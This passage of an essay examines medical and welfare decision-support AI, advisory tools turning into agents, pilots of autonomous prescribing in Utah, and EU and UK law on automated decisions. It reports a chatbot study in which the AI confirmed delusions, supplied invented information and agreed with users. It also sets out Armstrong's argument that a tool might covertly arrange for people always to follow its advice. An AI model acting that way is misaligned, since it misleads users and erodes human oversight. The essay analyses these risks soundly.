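After the software was gone, neither group did significantly better or worse than at the start. A modest loss is still possible, since some of the less experienced doctors did very few colonoscopies in the last phase. For experienced doctors, though, the results make a loss as large as the Polish one unlikely.

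Both studies may be right, because the Polish doctors were still using the software on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may fade once the software is removed. If so, the software may do no lasting harm to doctors' skill, but it could still affect their work in an ordinary week, when they might use it in one room and work without it in the next.

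Randomised experiments outside medicine also found short-term harm. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, 2026) reports trials with 1,222 people on tasks such as mathematics and reading. Those who had received AI help did worse and gave up more often once they had to work alone. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) reviews this and similar research and concludes that it doesn't by itself establish a lasting loss of skill.

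Losing a skill isn't always a problem. Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter also titled *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, argue that doctors with reliable software may shift their attention to other tasks, such as exposing the whole lining of the bowel. They consider this unsafe only if hospitals don't preserve the skills doctors need when the software is absent or wrong.

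Those skills are harder to preserve when a whole country uses the software. If one hospital's doctors lose the ability to work without it, the hospital can hire others or send patients elsewhere. If every hospital has used it for a generation, nobody may be left to teach those skills, and researchers would have no unassisted doctors to measure the loss against.

### Small tilts that add up

Among a thousand caseworkers who decide alone, some will be strict and some lenient. If this moves each caseworker's refusal rate by about five percentage points in a random direction, the effects mostly cancel, and the national rate typically shifts by only about 0.16 points (5/√1,000). If they all consult one model, its leaning doesn't cancel, because it pushes all their decisions in the same direction.

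The national shift depends on how many files get different advice and how far people follow it:

change in refusal rate = share of files whose advice changes × advice effect on those files.

Suppose an update to the fraud software changes its advice from "grant" to "deny" on 2% of files, all of them borderline, and caseworkers are 70 percentage points more likely to refuse a claim when the software advises it. The refusal rate rises by 1.4 points. In a country with two million claims a year, that is 28,000 more refusals. A caseworker with 500 files a year would refuse seven more people. If she normally refuses 20%, her yearly total varies by about nine anyway, so she'd have no reason to notice. Anyone who reopened one of the files would find a defensible decision, because a borderline case can reasonably go either way.

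The ministry might notice the national rise but could easily attribute it to the economy or to a change in who was applying. The tilt could also arise without anyone intending it. A vendor that keeps whichever version recovers the most money would tend to select a tilted one, and a programmer might introduce a tilt while fixing an unrelated fault.

Colonoscopy is a real example, and there the tilt is probably welcome. *Exploring the influence of endoscopist characteristics and artificial intelligence on adenoma detection* covers about 17,600 procedures. Doctors found adenomas in 29.5% of procedures with AI and 27.3% without it. A doctor who performs 200 a year would find adenomas in about four more patients, which she couldn't distinguish from luck. Over a million colonoscopies, the difference would be about 22,000 patients. The extra finds were mainly very small growths, and AI didn't increase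 the detection of advanced adenomas, so it is unclear how many cancers this would prevent.

### What millions of conversations show

General-purpose chatbots already advise people on this scale. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), by Sharma, McCain and colleagues, examines 1.5 million consumer conversations with the chatbot Claude from one week in December 2025. Most of the researchers worked at or with Anthropic, the AI company that makes Claude. They looked for conversations that could distort a user's picture of reality, replace the user's moral judgement or take over decisions that depend on personal values.

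Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, in which Claude might, for example, confirm a delusion or supply invented information, occurred in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Moderate or severe cases of any kind were much more common in some fields. They occurred in about 5% of conversations on health and wellness and 8% of those on relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1% of those on software development, which accounted for about 40% of use.

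Sharma and colleagues calculate that even at the low rate they found, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential to distort reality. Evidence that a user had actually adopted a false belief and acted on it appeared in 0.048% of conversations, and evidence of an action the user regretted in 0.018%. Both rates are probably underestimates, since people who regret taking advice don't always come back to say so.

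Most of this potential came from Claude agreeing with what users already believed or sounding certain about things it couldn't know. Users also approved of these conversations more often than average, so training on approval could make the problem worse. Moderate and severe cases became more common in feedback data between late 2024 and late 2025, but the researchers don't know whether this was because the models changed, the users changed, or different kinds of people left feedback.

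Another Claude model did the classifying. Its ratings were usually close to people's, but small errors matter more when cases are this rare. The study is also of little relevance to hospital or welfare software, whose users are professionals with files and colleagues to consult. It is more relevant to patients and claimants, who may ask a chatbot whether to see a doctor or appeal a refusal.

### What a shared system makes easier

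A shared system also has advantages over a thousand separate advisers, such as consistency. Two claimants with identical files should get the same answer, but with human caseworkers they often won't. *Human-machine collaboration in colorectal cancer screening* reports broad agreement that AI reduces variation between doctors in judging how well a patient's bowel has been cleaned for a colonoscopy.

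A shared system can also widen access to expertise. The less experienced Norwegian doctors gained most from the software while they used it, and the Nairobi clinics that gave clinical officers an AI assistant saw fewer errors in their records. A country can install software in thousands of clinics faster than it can train thousands of specialists. Gains in trials don't always last when a system is used this widely. *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer* notes that some studies of routine practice found smaller benefits than trials did, though a large study that randomised groups of patients or centres found the benefit could last at scale.

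Shared errors are also easier to correct. When Allegheny County discovered that zeros had replaced some families' histories, it could recalculate every affected score. If an office finds that a caseworker has misunderstood a rule, it has to retrain her and look for others who made the same mistake. With software, one correction reaches every office, and if the ministry has kept the old files, it can rerun them to find the people it wrongly refused.

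Correcting a shared model quickly helps only if somebody finds the error. Disagreement between offices is one of the main clues that something is wrong, and a shared model removes much of it. Speed is also a risk, because a faulty update can reach every office as quickly as a correction.

### Gradual disempowerment in a ministry

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that people could permanently lose control of the economy, culture and the state without any AI seizing power.

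In their account, institutions serve people for two reasons. People steer them deliberately, for instance by voting or going on strike, and institutions can't function without people's work. If AI does the work better and more cheaply, people lose some of both kinds of influence. Institutions then pursue whatever their incentives already reward, and fewer people are able to object. The problem spreads because companies that profit from AI can use their money to influence politics and public opinion. Eventually people can no longer command resources or affect outcomes, and can't reverse the change.

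The argument about work might apply to a welfare ministry. A minister who wants to refuse thousands of valid claims today needs many caseworkers to sign the refusals, and some would object or talk to journalists. An advisory tool leaves those caseworkers in place, but if they sign whatever it suggests, they are no longer much of a check. That check may never have been strong, since Dutch officials applied the all-or-nothing benefits rule for years.

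Kulveit and colleagues expect firms that insist on close human oversight to lose out to firms that don't. That could happen to a private insurer, but no rival can drive a welfare ministry out of business. Backlogs and tight budgets also push ministries to reduce oversight, though a parliament can choose to pay for slower decisions.

The claim about incentives fits the health cases better. Medicare's WISeR pilot pays companies a share of the savings from their reviews, so more effective software could refuse more care. But people designed that payment rule and could change it without changing the software.

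Kulveit and colleagues also expect organisations to stop investing in human skills that AI may soon replace. A health service that expects software to read its scans in ten years might train fewer radiologists now, and then have too few to manage without the software. Unlike a payment rule, this shortage would take many years to reverse.

The final step, irreversible loss of control, has the least evidence. Poland's job centres stopped using their profiling software after five years, and the Dutch government resigned over the benefits scandal. But these were simple tools, and the courts, journalists and politicians who dealt with them didn't depend on the same software. The argument is much stronger if they rely on the same model as the ministry, because its mistakes could then mislead both the ministry and the people meant to correct it.

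Kulveit and colleagues add that a state funded by taxes on AI profits would have little reason to represent citizens whose work it no longer needed. Yet health services already spend heavily on retired people, who no longer work but still have votes and families. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, points out that they all assume uninterrupted technical progress. If progress stalled while hospitals still needed nurses and ministries still needed caseworkers, those workers would keep much of their influence.

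None of the steps requires an AI with goals of its own, so the scenario could still happen if every model were honest and non-agentic. Using such models could slow it down, because an institution whose software only advises still needs people to carry out the advice.

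## How advisory tools acquire the power to act

A hospital or ministry can give an advisory model the power to act without changing the model. Someone only has to write a program that queries the model for the action that would work best and then carries out that action.

### The goal in the scaffold

Suppose a patient asks to renew her blood-pressure tablets. A scaffold lists three possible responses and asks a Predictor what would follow from each. If G is the outcome that the scaffold's owner wants, x is the information about the patient and a is a response, the scaffold chooses

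a* = the response a with the highest Q(G | x, do(a)),

and executes it. The invented figures below show the Predictor's answers for two different outcomes.

| Response | Blood pressure under control, no serious side effect in three months | Patient orders from the same company again |
|---|---|---|
| Renew for 90 days | 81% | 70% |
| Renew for 30 days and order a blood test | 86% | 55% |
| Send her to a doctor | 84% | 20% |

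The scaffold orders the blood test if G is the first outcome and sends her 90 days of tablets if G is the second. All six numbers can be undistorted, and the Predictor is the same in both cases. If the program also keeps notes and uses the result of each step to choose the next, the whole system pursues a goal over time, which makes it an agent by most definitions.

Bengio and colleagues accept that their guarantees "do not preclude the use of the Predictor as part of an agentic system", but they want any goal to be written in code that an auditor can read. They would let the scaffold search the web or query a database if this makes the current answer more accurate, if the result enters the Predictor only as evidence, and if the Predictor isn't trained to steer the world through such calls. Looking up a patient's last potassium result clearly qualifies. Ordering a new blood test would also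 make the answer more accurate, but someone would have to draw the patient's blood. Bengio and colleagues leave the design of a full agent to later work.

They add that an agent needs a cautious default action for when its proposal looks too risky. For this patient, the default would probably have to be passing the decision to a doctor, because she would run out of tablets if the agent did nothing.

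### From forecast to automatic order

Few clinics would go straight from a forecast to an automatic prescription. Suppose a clinic receives 60 renewal requests a day and changes its software in stages:

| What the software does | What the doctor does | Doctor's time per day |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasts the risk of renewing | Reads the record and writes the prescription (3 minutes each) | 3 hours |
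| Drafts the order | Checks, edits and signs it (1 minute each) | 1 hour |
| Lists the drafts with an "approve" button | Clicks (10 seconds each) | 10 minutes |
| Sends the order to the pharmacy | Looks at a sample afterwards | A few minutes |

By the third stage, the clinic has saved 170 of the doctor's 180 minutes. The fourth stage saves only the remaining ten, but it shortens the wait for a patient who sends a request on a Friday evening. The third stage also makes the fourth look harmless, because a doctor who spends ten seconds on a request can't be checking much, and the clinic seems to lose little by removing her.

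*When the Machine Starts to Act*, a researcher's account of a paper on this boundary, offers four tests for when advice becomes an act: whether the system can change something outside itself, whether it chooses the means, whether the consequences are hard to undo, and whether they matter to people. The automatic order meets most of them. The system only partly chooses the means, because an earlier doctor fixed the drug and dose. A pharmacy can cancel the order, but it can't reverse the effects of a tablet the patient has swallowed. By the first test, one-click approval is still advice, because a person presses the button. But if the doctor presses it every time, the patient gets the same tablets as under the automatic order. The tests apply to the software, so they can miss a de facto decision by its users to let it act.

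### The case that tools become agents

In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the essayist Gwern gives two reasons to expect agents to displace tools. The first is that people want results, and advice is only a means to them. A driver wants to be at her destination, and good directions are a substitute for being taken there. The second is that as the software improves, the human step accounts for more of the delay. Gwern cites Amdahl's law: if one step takes a share s of the total time, speeding up all the others can make the process at most 1/s times as fast. If a patient spends five minutes on a questionnaire and then waits 24 hours for a doctor's click, the doctor's step takes 99.7% of the time. A faster model would barely shorten the process, while removing the doctor would make it 289 times as fast.

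The human may also become the weaker part of the team. Gwern's example is "advanced chess", in which people play with the help of software. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the software to catch blunders. By about 2007, human mistakes, even slips of the mouse, increasingly decided games. Medicine has some parallels. The dermatology physicians, for example, would have scored higher by copying the model every time. But unlike a chess program, which has the whole position, a renewal program has only what the patient has told it and what the records contain.

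Gwern's other reason is that acting improves learning. A system that chooses its own data can learn more from less data, as when a clinical trial stops early because the answer is already clear. An agent can also always choose to only answer questions, so the best agent should be at least as good as the best tool.

This second argument is weaker for hospitals. Gwern notes that the agent needs enough data to learn in which cases acting doesn't help, and on a ward it would collect that data by making mistakes on patients. Also, most of the useful actions Gwern lists happen inside the computer, such as choosing which part of an image to examine, how long to compute or which records to train on. Developers can let software do all of this without letting it prescribe anything. When learning does require giving patients different treatments, researchers can write the trial's allocation rules in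 advance.

Stuart Armstrong, who co-wrote the 2012 study of Oracle AI, reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument in *Tools want to become agents*. If someone asks a capable tool for the best plan to reach a goal with the resources they have, the tool itself is one of those resources. For many goals, the best plan would therefore be to turn the tool into an agent that pursues the goal. The plan might do this without stating it openly, by arranging for people to consult the tool often and always follow its advice.

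One commenter objected that a tool told to do a finite task and stop would stop. Armstrong answered that it could still suggest a plan that creates an agent before stopping. He conceded, when told that all this was hypothetical, that he didn't know how far his toy example extends to real systems. His argument also assumes a tool that searches for plans, which a deterioration score doesn't do and the Predictor isn't meant to do. Another commenter worried that people will gradually make a tool more of an agent because each change seems like a good idea at the time. This worry is more ordinary and fits clinics and ministries better.

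*Aren't AIs just tools?*, a supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which Yudkowsky co-wrote, argues that AI companies are deliberately making their systems agentic because users want it and it makes business sense. A clinic that buys a general-purpose assistant for advice may therefore get one that can also act.

### What holds the step back

Gwern concedes that regulation, fear of rare disasters and the risk of many systems failing together may slow or stop the adoption of agents, "but the pressure will always be there". These obstacles are large in medicine.

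Liability affects which advisory tools companies allow to act alone. A company that sells advice can say that the doctor made the decision, but that defense is much harder to make when the software acted alone. Suppose an app charges $60 a year, and one user in 20,000 suffers an injury each year that costs the company $1 million in compensation. That comes to $50 per user. If such injuries happen to one user in a million, the cost is $1 per user. Companies that expect to pay for their mistakes are therefore likely to seek autonomy first where serious harm is very rare.

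Licensing is another, because normally only doctors and some other clinicians may prescribe in the United States, and making a model more accurate doesn't change that. But a licensing rule blocks only the fourth stage in the clinic's table, and a licensed doctor who approves 60 drafts in ten minutes still formally complies with it.

In other work, advice alone provides nearly all the benefit. A nurse has to be at the bedside to give an injection, so software that could order it without her would save little. A patient deciding whether to accept unpleasant treatment near the end of her life wants a good forecast, but she also wants to make the decision herself. The pressure Gwern describes is strongest for frequent, routine requests where someone is waiting for a signature.

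### Screening eyes and skin

In 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration authorised IDx-DR, now sold as LumineticsCore, the first medical AI it allowed to give a diagnostic result on its own. Staff in a general clinic photograph the retinas of a patient with diabetes, and the software directs them either to refer the patient to an eye specialist or to test again in a year. No eye doctor needs to look at the pictures. In a trial of 900 patients that Abràmoff and colleagues published that year, the software detected 87% of those with more than mild diabetic eye disease and correctly cleared 91% of the rest. Its maker carries malpractice insurance for the software's errors, which suits a product with one narrow task.

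Medicare payments may now help such products spread. In July 2026 Medicare proposed a separate payment category for clinical software that would cover 21 services from 2027, including retinal imaging for diabetic eye disease, according to Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026). The law firm notes that autonomous software is expensive to develop but costs almost nothing per additional use, so paying for each use could increase spending without a clear link to patients' health.

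In England, Skin Analytics' DERM assesses magnified photographs of suspicious moles. When a hospital uses it autonomously, a patient whose mole the software classifies as harmless can leave the urgent cancer pathway without a dermatologist seeing the photograph. A dermatologist assesses the remaining cases. In 2025 the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence, which advises the NHS on treatments and technology, recommended DERM for three years while hospitals gather more evidence. The hospital owes the patient a duty of care whether software or a dermatologist assesses the photograph.

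Both systems refer worrying results to a specialist and clear the other patients without human review. The specialist will catch many false alarms but won't see the patients whom the software wrongly cleared. In the retina trial, the software missed about one in eight patients with disease. A yearly test offers another chance to find a slow eye disease, but a missed melanoma leaves less time, so a hospital that stops checking cleared cases needs another way to find out what happened to those patients.

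### Prescription renewals in Utah

Utah's pilot with the company Doctronic goes further, because its software is meant to order treatment. A state office can suspend enforcement of particular rules for a company that wants to test an AI service. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) explains that Utah used this power in January 2026, when it agreed not to enforce its unprofessional conduct laws against Doctronic as long as the company keeps to a contract.

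The software may renew about 190 common drugs for 30, 60 or 90 days, including treatments for high blood pressure, diabetes and depression. It may not start a drug, change a dose or renew addictive substances. According to Medical Economics (2026), a chatbot first asks the patient about symptoms, side effects, other medicines and changes in health. The system then looks for warning signs and drug interactions, and if it finds none, it sends the order to a pharmacy. If something is unusual or uncertain, it defers to a clinician. Pharmacists can also refer any renewal to a Doctronic physician, according to Healthesystems.

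For now, a doctor has to approve each order first. This phase covers the first 250 patients, although Medical Economics reports it as 250 decisions for each class of drug. Even with a doctor approving orders, one of Doctronic's founders says in Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, "the AI is still doing all the work". Later, the company would check only samples.

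The results from the first five months come from Doctronic's own physicians. The software recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the first doctor agreed with 91% of those recommendations. When the first doctor wanted more information, a second reviewed the case, and at least one of them found 97% of the recommended renewals appropriate. At these rates, the software would recommend renewal for 720 of every 1,000 requests. The first doctor would not agree with about 65 of those recommendations, and neither doctor would find the renewal appropriate in about 22.

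The 97% figure is biased in the software's favor, because a second doctor reviewed a case only when the first had objected, so the second review could raise the agreement rate but never lower it. Like any override rate, both figures are hard to interpret without knowing what the doctors would have decided if they hadn't seen the recommendation, and nobody has reported that. The doctors also judged each case on the information the AI had gathered, so if the chatbot failed to ask about a recent fall, the reviewer would not have known about it either.

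The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the state's medical board, reports that reviewers agreed with the software as often as they agreed with each other. That is a fair standard for judgement calls but a weak test for rare disasters. If one renewal in 1,000 were seriously dangerous, there would be a 78% chance of finding none in 250 (0.999²⁵⁰). About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious incidents and no robust evidence of benefit yet.

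The Utah Medical Board (2026) called for the pilot's immediate suspension. It wrote that every refill requires a clinical reassessment, that patients could otherwise stay on outdated treatment for months or years, and that nobody had consulted the board. The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) replied that a licensed physician was reviewing every refill. That was a good answer in April, but the pilot is designed to phase out this review.

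The state did respond in other ways. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) examined whether renewals should require access to the patient's health record from her usual clinic. The slides list improved record requirements and an independent evaluation among the changes to the pilot.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) leaves a patient harmed by a prescription renewal free to sue the company, and requires the company to cover claims against the state office. The state can also end the agreement at any time and for any reason. Although the company is financially liable, the software has no licence to lose, whereas a doctor who renewed prescriptions carelessly could lose hers.

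Origo's *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?* (2026) reports that by October, nine months after the launch, a physician still had to approve every renewal. This suggests that institutions can be slow to change even when the state wants to move quickly.

### First prescriptions for acne

In the same month, Utah approved three more pilots. August AI's software would renew prescriptions for long-term conditions, and Expect Fitness's software would draft exercise plans for pelvic floor problems. Nolla Health has permission to issue first-time prescriptions. Adults with mild or moderate acne photograph their faces from five angles, and the app scores the acne and picks one of eight creams or gels. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026) reports that each prescription carries a clinician's name although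 no person writes it.

Physician oversight of Nolla's prescriptions shrinks in three stages. For the first 100 patients, physicians check each prescription before it goes out. For the next 400, the app sends prescriptions on its own, and a physician reviews them weekly afterwards. After that, a physician checks at least 10% of them once a month. To advance, the app must match the reviewers in at least 95% of cases and miss no "hard stop", meaning a patient who shouldn't have the drug at all.

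These tests are less strict than they sound. Doctronic's 91%, based on the first doctor's verdict, would fail a 95% benchmark, but its 97% would pass, so the result can depend on how the company counts. The strictness of the rule on hard stops depends on how many patients have one. If five of the first 100 patients do, software that misses a fifth of hard stops would still have about a one-in-three chance of catching all five (0.8⁵ ≈ 33%).

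The low stakes are a better argument for the pilot. The most likely side effects are redness, dryness and peeling. The app also costs about $5 a month, far less than a visit to a dermatologist. The medical board was also involved this time and chose a physician to oversee the reviews. Utah's agreements don't shield the companies from liability or lower the professional standard of care, according to Holland & Knight.

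### Ministers made of software

Governments have announced more powers for AI tools than they have shown in use. The best-known case is Diella, which began in early 2025 as a virtual assistant that helped Albanians obtain documents on the state's online portal. In September 2025 Prime Minister Edi Rama presented it as a "minister" who would take charge of public procurement and make tenders free of corruption. The government gave no details at the time of how people would oversee it. The decree on the new post made Rama himself responsible for the virtual minister, so the legal power stayed with a person. The assistant was a working system, but the ministerial role was only an announcement without records of real bids that the software had scored and rules on what followed from the scores.

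Drafting rules is a smaller step, and there is some evidence that governments are taking it. The United Arab Emirates announced in April 2025 that it would use AI to help write and revise its laws. In January 2026 ProPublica reported that the US Department of Transportation planned to draft regulations with Google's Gemini and had already used AI to draft an unpublished aviation rule. The software is still advisory, because officials have to adopt any rule it drafts. But every sentence they leave unchanged becomes law when they do, and an official with one afternoon to review 80 pages may leave most of the details as the model wrote them.

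Software already processes individual cases in Medicare's WISeR pilot, where it may approve requests but not refuse them on its own. This arrangement makes more sense here than it would in a screening clinic. A wrong approval mostly costs Medicare money, though a needless procedure can also hurt the patient. A person at least looks at each refusal.

### Permission and drift

Utah's pilots have a contract, a list of drugs, an end date and an office that can stop them. Doctronic must report each month how many requests its software accepted and denied, and how often physicians agreed with each kind of decision. People can oppose an arrangement like this, as the medical board did, because they know it exists.

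Spain never announced that VioGén would set the level of protection for women who report violence, but officers nearly always kept its score. The clinic with 60 requests a day could likewise reach the third stage of its table without a contract, through software updates alone, if each update saved time and left the doctor formally in charge. No one would be able to identify the day she stopped making the decisions.

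A system's power to act can also grow after it is authorised. Doctronic's doctors judged 31% of the software's clinical referrals to be overly cautious, and a founder told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more. That may well be right for patients who went without their tablets. But the company learns of needless caution when customers leave, while an unnoticed danger draws no complaints until someone is hurt, so repeated tuning is likely to make the software less cautious. The company also hopes to add injectable drugs, which it left out at first for safety. Under the draft agreement, the state office must approve changes to the company's plan in writing. Whether this covers changes to the software's caution could matter as much to patients as the list of drugs.

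## Where the law separates advice from decision

Utah's contract with Doctronic lists what the software may do on its own. Most laws contain no such list, so a regulator or court has to judge whether a tool's advice has become a decision by looking at how people use it. The problem is older than modern AI. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) describes a 1978 French law that barred courts from relying solely on automated processing for decisions that assess a person's behaviour.

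None of the legal tests below depends on whether a model has goals. They can still produce different results for the fraud score, which caseworkers usually follow, and the deterioration score, which pages a doctor when a patient's risk passes 20%.

### Decisions based "solely" on automation

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. An organisation may make such a decision only if a contract requires it, a law authorises it and protects the person affected, or that person explicitly consents. Tighter limits apply to health data.

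In 2017 the EU's data protection authorities wrote that a person's involvement must be more than token to take a decision outside the rule on "solely" automated decisions. They rejected the literal reading of "solely", under which any signature would be enough. A caseworker who signs "deny" without opening the file clearly fails the 2017 standard. It is less clear whether she meets it if she skims the file for six minutes and then follows the software's suggestion.

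The deterioration score seems safer when it pages a doctor, because the doctor examines the patient and often leaves without intervening. A patient with a risk of 19% triggers no page, and perhaps no doctor comes. Nurses who still make their usual rounds can call the team themselves, so the lack of a page matters little. But if the hospital has cut back the rounds because it relies on the software to monitor patients, the lack of a page might count as an automated decision with a significant effect.

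### When the score is the decision

SCHUFA, a German credit agency, scores people on how likely they are to repay a loan and supplies the scores to lenders. After a lender refused her a loan, a woman known as OQ asked SCHUFA for the data it held on her. SCHUFA disclosed her score and outlined its method, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It also argued that the lenders made the actual decisions.

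In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) ruled that producing such a score is itself an automated decision if the score plays a "determining role" in whether a bank grants credit. The German court that referred the case had found that banks almost always refused a loan when the score was too low. The CJEU was also concerned that if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, people would have a gap in protection. SCHUFA would not have to explain the score, and the bank generally couldn't, because it doesn't know how SCHUFA calculated it.

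Verfassungsblog (2023), a constitutional law blog, points out that the ruling rests on a factual finding about how the bank used the score. The same score could therefore count as a decision for one lender and as information for another. A company that sells scores may not know which law applies to it until it learns how its customers use the scores.

The finding was also closer to an agreement rate than to an advice effect, because a bank might have refused many low-scoring applicants anyway for earning too little. An agreement rate can also understate the effect of advice. Caseworkers might overrule the fraud score too often to be following it in "almost all" cases, yet the score could still change most outcomes. The CJEU set no numerical threshold, so a later court could still find that such advice plays a determining role.

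If the fraud score met the test, the office could keep using it only under a national law that authorises the automated decision and gives claimants safeguards, including the right to have a person intervene. The GDPR's preamble mentions fraud and tax-evasion monitoring as something such a law may authorise. Consent would be a doubtful basis, since a claimant who needs the money can hardly refuse. The office also couldn't easily blame its vendor. SCHUFA scored people on its own account, but when a vendor only follows the office's instructions, the office is normally responsible for both the score and the refusal.

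Claimants would gain a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved". According to Rijo, the CJEU held in 2025 that an organisation must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied. An organisation that thinks this would reveal a trade secret must put that claim to the data protection authority or a court rather than refuse to answer.

Article 22 may change, because the European Commission proposed relaxing it in November 2025 as part of the Digital Omnibus package. AK Europa (2026), which represents Austrian workers in Brussels, criticised the proposal for moving away from a general ban on fully automated decisions. Member states seem to have resisted it too. The digital-rights network EDRi reported in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) that the member states' first compromise text appeared to drop the change. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026)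 announced that member states agreed on a negotiating position on 21 October. The Society for Computers & Law's summary of that position, *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules*, lists several amendments to the GDPR but none to Article 22. Negotiations can't begin until the European Parliament settles its own position, so the current wording still applies.

### Material influence in the AI Act

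The EU's AI Act regulates systems mainly by their use. Software that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for benefits is classed as high-risk and must meet requirements for data quality, testing, record-keeping and human oversight. Article 6(3) exempts a system that poses no significant risk of harm, for example by "not materially influencing" the outcome of a decision.

This exemption covers only limited tasks, such as sorting incoming documents or spotting duplicate applications, and not advisory tools in general. It never covers a listed system that profiles people, which means evaluating personal aspects such as their finances, health or behaviour. A fraud-scoring system profiles every claimant, so it would be high-risk even if caseworkers ignored its scores.

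The deterioration score would usually be high-risk under a separate part of Article 6, to which the exemption doesn't apply. That part covers medical devices that need certification from an outside body. Software that informs treatment normally counts as a medical device in the EU, and most such software needs this certification.

For most scores about people, nobody has to prove how much the advice influences the decision, so the Act is easier to enforce than the SCHUFA test. The disadvantage is that a vendor has the same duties whether officials follow its score blindly or treat it as one factor among many.

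Article 14 requires the developer of a high-risk system to design it so that its overseers can understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, and disregard or reverse its output. The organisation using the system must choose overseers with enough training and authority. Both duties concern what overseers are able to do rather than how they act in practice. Planted errors misled many of the physicians in Pakistan despite their AI training, so making overseers aware of automation bias may not reduce it much.

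When an authority bases a harmful decision on the output of a listed high-risk system, the Act also lets the person affected ask what role the system played and what the main elements of the decision were. Unlike Article 22's protections, this right covers decisions that aren't solely automated. A refused claimant could therefore ask how the fraud score was used even if a caseworker had read the whole file.

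These protections will take effect later than lawmakers first planned. Under the AI part of the Omnibus, adopted on 29 June 2026, the high-risk duties apply to listed uses such as benefits from 2 December 2027, and to regulated products such as medical devices from 2 August 2028. Until then, claimants must rely mainly on the GDPR and national law.

### Meaningful involvement in the United Kingdom

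The UK kept the GDPR after leaving the EU but replaced Article 22 on 5 February 2026. Under the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider how far profiling produced the decision.

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data regulator, says in its draft guidance *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026) that the reviewer should look at the relevant data, understand the system's limits and have the authority to change the outcome. The review must happen in every case, before the decision takes effect. Occasional spot checks don't count, because they would leave some people's cases unreviewed.

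The caseworkers in the fraud example would probably fail this test. They have the authority to disagree but little time to look at the evidence. An office where refusals take effect on Friday unless someone objects would fail more clearly, at least for files that nobody opened. The later stages of Utah's pilots, in which doctors check only a sample of prescriptions afterwards, wouldn't qualify as meaningful involvement either.

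The fraud score can still be lawful if it fails the test. If a decision uses no health data or other specially protected information, the office may generally automate it, provided claimants can learn about the decision, make representations, contest the result and get a person to intervene. In written evidence for the Data (Use and Access) Bill, Public Law Project objected that this removes people's existing right not to have computers make significant decisions about them, except where protected data is involved.

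The new approach has some merit. Where the law bans automation, an office that wants to automate has a reason to keep a caseworker who approves everything the software produces. In the UK, it can instead admit that the software decides and provide the safeguards. The ICO describes this as a choice for employers in *Meaningful human involvement*, but many employers don't seem to realise they are making it. Inside Privacy's *UK ICO Consults on Draft Automated Decision Making Guidance* reports that the regulator found they described their recruitment tools as decision support, although often nobody was meaningfully involved.

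But the safeguards mostly help people who use them. A claimant has to notice the mistake, understand that she can contest it and manage without the money in the meantime. If claimants appealed as rarely as patients allegedly did in the nH Predict case, a right to contest would correct very few errors.

Hospitals face stricter rules because they use health data. The ICO's *What is ADM?* (2026) gives the example of software that sorts incoming patients by urgency. If no person is meaningfully involved, this counts as automated decision-making, and the hospital would need either the patient's explicit consent or another legal ground backed by a substantial public interest. An unconscious patient can't consent, so in practice the hospital would need the public-interest ground or a clinician who reviews the result before it takes effect.

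The same Act applies a much weaker test to the intelligence services. Their decisions count as entirely automated only if nobody has "an opportunity" to accept, reject or influence them. The rule would therefore not apply if an official could have objected but never looked. Ministers can also make regulations, with Parliament's approval, that define when human involvement is meaningful in the general test. A future government could use that power to require a proper reading of each file, or to count a quick signature as meaningful involvement.

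*Humans in the lead* (2026), a report on local government by LOTI and Shoosmiths, notes that even when a public body falls outside the scope of these rules, other data protection and public-sector rules often still require transparency and human review.

### Software that clinicians can check

The United States has no general federal equivalent of Article 22. For clinical software, much depends on whether the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates it as a medical device. In 2016 Congress exempted some software that supports clinicians' decisions. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) and Arnold & Porter's *FDA Cuts Red Tape on Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), both by law firms, set out the conditions. The software must:

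- not analyse medical images, or patterns and signals from devices that acquire them;
- display or analyse medical information;
- support or provide recommendations to a health professional;
- enable that professional to "independently review the basis" for the recommendations, so that the intent is not for her to "rely primarily" on them.

The last condition comes closest to separating advice from decision, but it concerns what the software is intended for. A developer can meet it by clearly showing the reasons for the advice, even if most doctors never read them. The condition also assumes that a professional who can see the reasons can judge the advice, and Jabbour and colleagues' heatmap study casts doubt on that.

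Until January 2026, the FDA interpreted the law as requiring exempt software to offer a list of options. Critics complained that this forced developers to invent choices where clinical guidelines pointed to a single best treatment, according to the law firm Frier Levitt. The agency now says it won't enforce the device rules against software that gives one recommendation if only one is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. The old requirement had little experimental support. In the sepsis trial, physicians who saw several options did not choose better treatments than those who saw one recommendation.

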